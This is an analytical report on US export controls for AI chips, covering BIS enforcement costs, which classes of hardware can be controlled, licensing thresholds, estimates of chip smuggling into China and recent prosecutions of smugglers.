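Matthew Axelrod, a former head of enforcement at BIS, said that the bureau couldn't succeed "by end-use checks and investigations alone" and needed companies to invest in compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New era for export enforcement likely to endure, official says*. The November 2026 rule relies heavily on companies. According to the National Law Review, an exporter of AI chips must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether companies from restricted countries own those customers directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. The exporter must also warn the buyer that a later change to restricted use will need approval from BIS.

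Exporters must report even those sales to American companies that the rule exempts from licensing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the rule runs to 132 pages and that BIS considers renting such computing power to Chinese companies to have been illegal since 2023. Companies could therefore face penalties for business they believed was lawful.

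To comply with these controls, companies must pay staff and lawyers and wait for licences. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025. It also answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before, which suggests that many exporters find the rules hard to follow. Help may soon be harder to get. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement more and engages less with industry. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) criticises the new budget request for not addressing the licence backlog or the need for better guidance for businesses.

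Much of the cost of monitoring is the same whether a company sells 100 chips or 100,000, so small dealers pay more per chip. Some may leave the business. That would shorten the chain between the factory and the user and make tracking easier, but leave buyers with fewer suppliers.

The larger problem is that a company loses a sale each time it turns away a suspicious buyer, and a competitor may be less careful. The House Foreign Affairs Committee alleges that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries for its sales to China. Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions. In a separate case, an indictment accuses a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert the company's products.

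Penalties are meant to offset this temptation, and they have grown. BIS counted $16 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, $252 million for exports to a blacklisted company. Large manufacturers have good reason to fear such a fine, but a shell company set up for a few shipments doesn't, because its owners can close it before BIS fines it. BIS therefore wants manufacturers to look beyond their immediate customers.

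Government inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. Staff of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that promotes American exports, carry out some end-use checks for BIS. A 2025 audit of firearms exports by the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) found that BIS lacked reasonable assurance that these staff were qualified and impartial.

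### Is enforcement worth the cost?

Many exporters argue that broad controls cost them a great deal and achieve little. Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu* reports that in May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called export control a failure. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and the company had warned of $5.5 billion in write-downs. Huang argued that the controls had driven Chinese customers to domestic suppliers and prompted Beijing to invest heavily in them. India's response to the supercomputer controls makes his argument plausible, even though Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling more chips.

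BIS has used similar language about its own AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. Under a new administration, BIS never enforced the rule and wrote that it would have "suffocated the global AI industry". Most buyers in most countries have no connection with a hostile government, so a worldwide requirement would have delayed many harmless sales for each dangerous one it stopped.

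Supporters of stricter enforcement compare its cost with the harm it might prevent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to Congress that smugglers had already moved billions of dollars' worth of AI chips into China, and that stopping them would take more officers in the field. The enforcement unit's $122 million is about 2% of the write-downs Nvidia warned of. If diverted chips made even one serious cyberattack or weapons project more likely, a much larger budget would be easy to justify. This assumes that extra officers would prevent diversion, which BIS's record with its existing checks gives some reason to doubt.

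Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has claimed that enforcement agents would bring in three to ten times their cost in fines each year. Penalties in 2025 came to about 2.7 times the enforcement unit's current budget, so the lower figure is roughly right if one counts only the cost of the agents. But the income is erratic. BIS imposed $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, nearly all of it on Applied Materials. Fines are also a poor measure of success, since a control that deterred every violation would produce no fines.

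The two sides are mostly talking about different costs. Exporters lose more sales when the rules cover more products and buyers, while governments spend money checking that buyers obey them. A government could restrict fewer products and buyers and watch those more closely, which would cost honest sellers less and make smuggling harder. Under a broad rule with few inspectors, honest companies lose business by obeying while smugglers run little risk.

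The government's plan for H200 sales to China includes a 25% fee, which could in principle pay for the inspectors. If each of the 879,000 approved chips sold for $10,000, which is probably well below the real price, the fee would raise about $2.2 billion, seven times the enforcement budget that Kessler requested. The fee can't have raised much yet, because so few chips have shipped. It would also give the government a financial reason to allow doubtful sales, a conflict of interest that exporters already have.

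## Which kinds of AI hardware can be controlled today?

AI chips are much cheaper to inspect in data centres than if they were scattered among offices. Whether a government can control AI hardware therefore depends partly on the form people use, which may be a large data centre, a cabinet, a single chip, a gaming card or an ordinary processor.

### Four properties of computing power

The main modern account comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, asked what a government could regulate if it wanted to influence AI development. Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it for almost nothing and nobody can recall the copies. A chip is a physical object with a limited capacity.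 Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other inputs:

- detectability: training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, which need a large building and a lot of electricity;
- excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it;
- quantifiability: an official can count chips and compare their speed, memory and connections;
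- a concentrated supply chain: a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of the best chips.

They rate computing power high on all four. This shows that governments can control chips more easily than ideas, but not that they can do so easily or at a tolerable cost.

Sastry and colleagues' list overlaps with the factors Goodman and colleagues used in 1995, since large machines are easy to detect and a control threshold needs a measure of performance. Its main addition is the concentration of production. Goodman and colleagues considered whether a machine contained a custom part that only one company made, but they paid more attention to what happened after the sale. Sastry and colleagues give less weight to resale, age and servicing, although they discuss an international registry of AI chips, which could help governments follow resold ones.

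Resale will matter more as chips age. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that American data centres are already retiring the H200, a chip that Chinese companies were still seeking licences to buy.

Tang and Tran also report a detection problem raised by a working group at their think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology. If a developer can split a job across about ten groups of chips, a government may have to set its monitoring threshold ten times lower to detect the job, and would then have to watch many more harmless customers. Some members replied that ordinary research uses so much less computing power than the largest training jobs that a well-chosen threshold could still exclude most customers from monitoring.

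Sastry and colleagues warned that better algorithms and hardware would reduce the number of chips a given task needs, and that some dangerous specialised models need little computing power. They recommended that governments leave small-scale computing alone and regularly review what they control.

### Control at the factory

Sastry and colleagues cite market figures from 2020 to 2023. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips to other companies' designs, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the type of processor in most AI chips. These shares may have fallen since, partly because China now makes more of its own AI chips. But a new competitor still needs years and billions of dollars to catch up.

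This concentration lets governments check chips before sale. Under American rules, chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule requires a licence before a factory or packaging company can transfer such chips anywhere in the world, unless the designer is on an approved list or counts as "authorized". Designers headquartered in some countries, including Israel, can no longer count as authorized. The United States can apply these rules to a Taiwanese factory because they also cover foreign goods made with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept the worldwide reach of that provision for AI chips.

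Checking orders at a few factories costs much less than visiting a thousand data centres. These checks can stop a Chinese company from having a restricted chip made under another company's name, and they give a fairly good count of existing chips. But a factory's records show only who ordered the chips, not who owns them later.

### Five classes of hardware

Some figures in the table below come from *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. It estimates that 50,000 H100-class chips would cost about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each, and describes data centres that can supply up to 130 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet of servers). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* (Воробьев, 2026) reviews Nvidia's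 top gaming card for the Chinese market. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Class | Number | Price | Size and power | Makers | Buyers and channels | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centres | About 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023, not all for AI | $1.25 billion for 50,000 H100-class chips, without the building | A large building, over 100 megawatts | Many builders, few chip designers | Cloud companies and AI developers, built to order | High |
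| Rack-scale systems | — | $2.8 million on the black market; list price — | One cabinet, up to 130 kilowatts | Nvidia for most chips, several companies for assembly | Data-centre operators, through server makers | Fairly high while in one piece |
| Single AI chips and servers | Millions of chips | About $25,000 per H100-class chip | Chips easy to carry; power — | Nvidia dominant, AMD and others | Data-centre operators, through server makers and resellers | High at the factory, low after resale |
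| Gaming graphics cards | — | — | 33 by 14 cm, up to 576 watts | Few chip designers, many card makers | Gamers, 3D artists and AI developers, through shops | Low |
| Ordinary processors able to run AI | — | — | Fit in a standard server; power — | Intel, AMD and others, some of them Chinese | Almost anyone who runs servers, through all channels | Low |

### Large data centres and racks

Data centres above 100 megawatts are the closest modern equivalent of the old Cray supercomputers. About 140 existed in 2023, fewer than half the number of main-model Crays in use in the early 1990s. Nobody can move one, and its power supply and cooling are hard to hide. Underground data centres exist, but Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer in one. The number of large sites has presumably grown since 2023, but it could grow many times over before governments had trouble listing them all.

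Most of the capacity is also in countries friendly to the United States. CSIS reports that the United States had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and that it and 18 close allies together had more than three quarters. Malaysia is an important exception. Analysts expected its capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leasing 628 megawatts of that. Officials can easily find sites of this size, but they can't tell from outside who rents the chips.

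The November rule also applies to much smaller installations. Its threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP equals about 750 H100 chips. One of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips counts as nearly four H100s under CSIS's conversion, so about 200 of them reach the threshold. They would fit in three racks of 72 and use about 0.4 megawatts, less than 0.5% of the power of a 100-megawatt site. Three racks in an ordinary data centre are not detectable in the sense Sastry and colleagues meant, so the government depends on the operator to report them. Operators that already supply this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

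Racks are fairly easy to control while they stay in one piece, because they are heavy and few buildings can supply 130 kilowatts to a single cabinet. Several companies assemble them, but the November rule still covers racks built abroad, since it applies to American chips inside a foreign product however small their share of its value.

The black-market price of $2.8 million is more than five times $500,000, the price above which Goodman and colleagues expected few buyers. It also shows that some racks, or at least offers of them, reach the black market. The price had risen sharply by November, perhaps because supply was shrinking, demand had grown, or both.

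### AI chips and the limits of 2023

A single AI chip is much less like a Cray. Companies have asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China alone. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s under a rule that caps its purchases at half of what American customers receive. That implies American customers were getting nearly two million H200s, about 20 times the 100,000 units at which Goodman and colleagues wanted governments to sharply reduce controls. At $25,000 each, the chips are also far below the price at which Goodman and colleagues expected the market to widen.

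The National Academies panel's eight-part test for a commodity gives a less discouraging result. H100-class chips meet the conditions on number and size, buyers can get them in several ways, and companies other than Nvidia can repair them. Their price is right at the $25,000 limit. But they need a server and trained staff, no supplier outside American control makes them, and Tang and Tran report that Chinese chips still lagged behind the H200 in software and networking. H100-class chips therefore meet four or five of the eight conditions, and a commodity had to meet six.

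American export rules use performance to define which chips are controlled. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia disabled some connections or processing cores to make weaker versions for China, such as the A800 and H800, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The limits that BIS introduced a year later therefore use two measures (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The first is total processing performance (TPP). A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, according to the rule text republished by Gomsa (2026). The second is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

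| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips for China in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with refusal the normal answer |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with refusal the normal answer |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

The density limit makes it harder to avoid the controls by selling more, smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it needs a licence even though its TPP is below 4,800. If the same chip had an area of 900 square millimetres, its density would be 4.4 and the exporter would only have to give notice. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 needs neither a licence nor notice, but a buyer would need more than ten of them to match an H200 and would lose performance in connecting them.

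These limits are based on how useful a chip is for AI, which corresponds to the upper bound in the 1995 method. That method also requires checking what restricted buyers can get anyway. The 2023 rule exempted gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy a data-centre chip rated at 2,000 could buy a gaming card with twice that rating. By TPP alone, the lower limits are below the performance of hardware that nobody can control.

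These limits are still defensible, because TPP leaves out memory and the connections between chips, much as MTOPS left out software. Data-centre chips usually have faster memory and better connections, which matter when thousands of chips train one model. A buyer who has to use gaming cards pays more for a worse result. That is a partial success by the standard of Goodman and colleagues, but a smaller one than the TPP figures suggest. Neither of the main rules issued in 2026 lists a change to these limits among its main provisions.

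### Sales to China

Since January 2026, however, Chinese companies have been able to get licences for chips far above the 2023 limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 16,000. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 by CSIS's conversion, so licence applications for it are still normally refused. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* confirms that the government never approved sales of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

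Some of the licence conditions are easier to enforce than others. An American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, which cheaply and reliably confirms what the chips can do. BIS can check the cap of half of American shipments from the sellers' accounts, without knowing where any chip is. It has few accounts to check because there are so few sellers.

The buyer must also screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. Tang and Tran think these conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China. Even the buyer's identity can be in doubt. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company that BIS had approved to buy H200s. Reporters found its listed address empty, and the industrial park's managers had no record of it. Two analysts suspected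 it was a front for companies linked to a restricted investment firm. New Matrix may have a real office elsewhere, but a single visit to the listed address before approval would have raised doubts about the company.

China's own import rules have held back many of the licensed chips. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company was understood to have a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October, before it stopped shipping them.

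These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would pay for only 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. The 600,000 may include earlier sales or chips that nobody has paid for yet. The sales show that exports had grown a great deal since July, when Kessler said there were very few. A 25% fee on the $2.4 billion may already have raised $600 million.

### Gaming cards

Nvidia's RTX 5090D v2 measures 33 by 14 centimetres and fits in a backpack. Shops sell such cards to people who have no reason to explain how they will use them. The cards meet at least six of the National Academies panel's eight conditions for a commodity, even though Nvidia designs the processor and few factories could make it. Concentrated production helps a government decide which cards come onto the market, but it does little to keep a card already on general sale from a particular buyer.

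The 2023 rule exempted chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. For more powerful gaming cards, exporters could notify BIS and wait 25 days for a decision instead of applying for a full licence. BIS wrote that it wanted to avoid capturing more and more consumer chips as performance improved, but the best gaming cards eventually pass any fixed limit. Nvidia has responded with weaker cards for China, such as the RTX 4090D.

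The 5090D v2 has 24 gigabytes of memory, down from the original's 32, and a narrower memory connection. Воробьев found it only about 5% slower in games at high resolutions, but the cuts matter more for large AI models. Telepolis.pl's *Chiny zatrzasnęły drzwi. Najbardziej ucierpi na tym NVIDIA* reports that Chinese workshops get around the limit on memory capacity by moving the processor to a new circuit board with as much as 48 gigabytes, more than the unrestricted card has. Owners similarly upgraded the CS6400 in the 1990s by adding processor boards. The new board doesn't change the TPP, but a memory limit at export loses much of its effect if a workshop can double the memory afterwards.

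China may have restricted the card more severely than the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* relays a Financial Times report that Chinese customs put the card on a list of banned goods in May 2026. The newspaper cited a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Colorful, which makes the cards, denied that there had been a ban and launched a new version in June. Colorful's denial doesn't settle the matter, because it wants to sell cards, but it would be unlikely to launch a product it expected customs to seize.

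A large group of gaming cards is easier to find than a single one. It takes about 2,500 cards, at just under 4,800 TPP each, to reach 12 million TPP. At 576 watts per card, they would use about 1.4 megawatts, more than three times as much as the equivalent GB300 racks. But the November rule covers only chips already on the control list, so cards below 4,800 TPP apparently don't count towards its threshold. The seller also decides whether to market a card for data centres, and nothing stops a buyer from filling a warehouse with gaming cards.

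The exemption is still reasonable. Sastry and colleagues didn't expect small consumer devices to suit training or running the most powerful models, because those models need fast connections between many chips. Inspecting millions of gamers would be expensive and prevent little. But gaming cards can run smaller models, and someone who has obtained a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it.

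### Ordinary processors

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor found in every server and personal computer. BIS probably didn't mean to restrict CPUs in 2022 and 2023, since it left them out of its list of intended chip types. However, the rules apply to any chip that exceeds the limits, and manufacturers have been adding circuits to CPUs that speed up AI calculations. CSET examined more than 900 products and found 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors that appeared to need notice before export to China. Tesla's D1 chip and three models from Tachyum, a smaller company, might need a full licence.

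CPUs do badly on almost every factor that makes hardware controllable. Companies use them in ordinary servers for non-AI work and buy them through the same channels as any other office equipment. Loongson, T-Head and HiSilicon offer Chinese alternatives.

Even a CPU's performance is harder to measure than Sastry and colleagues' idea of quantifiability suggests. Manufacturers rarely publish the figure needed to calculate TPP, so an exporter has to multiply the number of cores by operations per core per cycle and cycles per second. For example, a processor with 64 cores that each perform 2,000 8-bit operations per cycle would have a TPP of 2,048 at its normal speed of 2 billion cycles per second, and 3,072 at a temporary top speed of 3 billion. The 2,400 limit falls between these figures, and CSET found that BIS hadn't said which speed to use.

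Factory checks also work less well for CPUs. BIS told factories to look more closely at designs with both high-bandwidth memory, which most AI chips use, and more than 50 billion transistors. Few CPUs have such memory, so a restricted CPU would usually pass unnoticed. CSET recommended a separate warning sign for CPUs if BIS wanted to keep controlling them.

If CPUs were exempt from controls, Chinese companies could use them to run models and save their AI chips for training. Alibaba's cloud business already advertises Intel's Xeon CPUs for running models. But if CPUs were controlled, Intel could probably keep selling them to China by disabling the AI circuits, as it has done with other circuits. Intel received 27% of its 2023 revenue from China, and CSET expects that fear of further restrictions would lead Chinese customers to buy domestic processors. CPUs aren't well suited to training large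 models, so the security gain is probably too small to justify a control this hard to enforce.

### Many small chips, few makers

AI chips are small and number in the millions, like the workstations that Goodman and colleagues considered uncontrollable. But fewer companies make them than made workstations, and most are used in large buildings that are easy to find. Whether these differences outweigh the similarities depends on how many chips a restricted buyer needs and whether the chips have to be in one place.

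A developer that wants to train a leading model might need 50,000 GB300 chips. In modern racks, these would use about 90 megawatts. The developer would struggle to hide the order from Nvidia or the power use from the local electricity company. A laboratory that only wants to run an existing model, or train a small one, might manage with 200 chips. It could buy them from several dealers and put them in a building that already has enough power for a small factory.

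Even a low rate of loss can supply many buyers of this kind. If 1% of the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China went to the wrong users, the nearly 8,800 chips lost would be enough for 11 installations at the November rule's threshold, but for less than a tenth of a 100,000-chip data centre.

For AI chips, the lower bound of controllability is therefore better measured by the number of chips working together than by the speed of one chip. The November rule already sets its threshold this way, but 200 chips are so easy to house that the threshold is probably well below the lower bound for an operator who wants to hide. The threshold is more realistic for commercial data centres, which keep records of their customers and would lose their supply of chips if BIS caught them breaking the rule.

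## What does chip smuggling show about how well control works?

Smuggling is the closest thing to a test of how well controls on AI chips work, because nobody can observe what would have happened since 2022 without them.

One can try to judge how well control works by how many chips smugglers have moved to China, how much more than the normal price buyers pay, how long they wait, and what share of the smuggling the authorities detect, but each measure is partial. A large quantity may reflect strong demand as much as weak control. The price premium leaves out buyers who gave up. The first few chips may arrive quickly even if it takes years to collect 50,000. Nobody can directly measure the share detected, because that would require knowing the total smuggled.

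Prosecutions can't show how many chips are smuggled, for the same reason. If prosecutors bring charges over 50,000 chips, smugglers may have moved 60,000 or 500,000. Cases may rise from one year to the next because smuggling increased or just because there were more investigators.

### Estimates of the total

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. It gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) had guessed that only hundreds of chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year.

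Grunewald and Fist had no count of smuggled chips, so they built a model from cases reported in the press. It covers small purchases through resellers and large ones by data-centre companies that pass on some of their chips. They gave each uncertain quantity, such as the number of these companies and the size of their orders, a range of plausible values. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and recorded the total each time. The result is so uncertain because they had to estimate all the other cases from a few known ones.

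CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers may well advertise chips they don't yet have. But the listings suggest a much larger trade than CNAS had expected in 2023.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a larger estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents in total through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured by its theoretical speed on 8-bit numbers, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

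Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from public allegations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that count because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had probably found between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%. Studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced this guess.

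The estimated total depends largely on the guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Suppose the known cases, after the reduction, come to 150,000 H100-equivalents. If they are 80% of the total, smugglers moved about 190,000. If they are 25%, the total is 600,000, and if they are 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's own range from this method is almost the same, at 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second method, which follows CNAS, multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 for the two years.

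ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has published an estimate too. The table gives all three in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI compares them, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | — | — |
| ChinaTalk | — | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

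The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for half of its own estimate. Epoch AI also averaged its two results, which made the combined range narrower than either one. That narrowing assumes the two methods have unrelated errors, but both use several of the same press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

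Trade statistics offer a way to estimate smuggling that doesn't depend on anyone being caught. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were H100-class chips that cost $25,000 each, it would amount to 128,000 chips. Some of the servers may have held no restricted chips, and customs offices often record goods in transit differently. But this is only one route, so the gap fits a total of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips better than tens of thousands.

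The smallest figures come from C4ADS, an American non-profit that counts only what it can prove with documents. C4ADS (2026) found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities over about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

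### Smuggled chips and China's legal supply

About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The CNAS estimate of the number smuggled in that year is about a seventh of the legal total. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its own Ascend 910B chips in 2024.

Smuggled chips make up a much larger share when measured by computing power, because most of the legal chips were weaker versions that Nvidia made for China. China imported almost $18 billion worth of one such chip, the H20, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. Together these H20s had only as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled in 2024 alone is nearly three-quarters of that.

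Epoch AI reports that the publicly alleged smuggling cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then be about 20% of China's total at the low end of the range, 35% at the median and 57% at the high end. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 is lower, at 10% of the capacity China acquired for training models, with a range from 1% to 40%.

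That 660,000 is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what the American company xAI alone had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Premiums and delays

The buyer of a smuggled chip pays the normal price plus a premium that covers the smugglers' expenses, risk and profit. That premium shows how much the controls have raised the price for someone determined to get the chip.

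Epoch AI puts black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. In one deal, about 2,000 chips that would normally have cost $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of only 28%. Court papers suggest a premium of roughly 42% for complete servers. According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, prosecutors say one defendant bought 27 servers with H100 chips from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. A Chinese buyer ordered servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, which is $400,000 per server if each held eight chips.

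In the largest US smuggling case, chips equivalent to 141,000 H100s cost about $2.5 billion. At that rate, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s would cost about $11.7 billion. A markup of 50–100% would add about $6 billion to $12 billion, which Chinese companies could otherwise have spent on more chips.

A low premium on smuggled chips may mean that smuggling is easy or that few people want the chips, so it is easier to interpret alongside the quantity sold. In the summer of 2025, that quantity was large. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times investigation, described traders openly advertising restricted chips on Chinese social media. One distributor said "There's no shortage" and compared the trade to a seafood market.

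That surge followed the American restriction on the H20. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall after Washington lifted the restriction in July, but China soon discouraged H20 purchases itself, and the later trend is unclear. The amount of smuggling therefore depends partly on what buyers can get legally, so it may fall when a government allows more sales, even if that government is no better at stopping it.

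Rental prices are some evidence against a severe shortage of AI chips in China. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent there than in the United States. But the low prices may also mean that many small companies owned servers that were no use to developers who needed thousands of connected chips.

The first smuggled units of a new chip model reach China within a few months, which is fast by Cold War standards. Prosecutors allege that servers with Nvidia's B200 began to arrive in April 2025, and by July the Financial Times found the B200 widely available there. Large groups of connected chips presumably take longer, but the estimates don't show how large the biggest Chinese installations of smuggled chips are. Data centres that use Chinese chips, the legal alternative, are smaller than the best American sites. Epoch AI estimates that a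 Huawei data centre of this kind in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

### American prosecutions

The American cases began with fairly small quantities. In November 2025 prosecutors charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals with smuggling, conspiracy and money laundering over several hundred chips. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia) reports that the shipments allegedly began in 2023 and included at least 50 H200s. On 8 December the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which targeted another US-based smuggling operation. President Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, as The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes.

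In the largest case, prosecutors on 19 March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company in Southeast Asia. The charges were conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to defraud the United States (Scannell 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, has pleaded guilty (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third man, who worked in Super Micro's Taiwan office, was at large when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which says the men broke its rules.

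Even in this case, the quantity that reached China is uncertain. The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the Southeast Asian company bought. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests elsewhere that most of the rest did too. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the total reached China.

Six days later, prosecutors charged two Americans and a Chinese national with plotting to send 600 restricted chips worth $170 million to China, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That would be about $283,000 per chip, far more than any other reported price but almost exactly the price of an H100 server, so the 600 were probably servers containing about 4,800 chips. On 1 October authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California, over servers worth more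 than $300 million that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Lui faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to commit money laundering.

In the larger schemes, control was weakest at the first legal sale. When Lui allegedly shipped servers to Malaysia and Singapore, buyers there needed no licence, so no official reviewed the transaction. Control then depended on checks by companies that earned money from the sale. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say auditors did check the Southeast Asian company but the defendants deceived them. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that this one customer provided a twentieth of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025. A customer that large is easy to notice, even if the chips are small.

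### Enforcement in transit countries

Singapore acted earlier than the United States. It charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the final users in transactions worth about $390 million, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors described a senior manager at Nvidia as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports.

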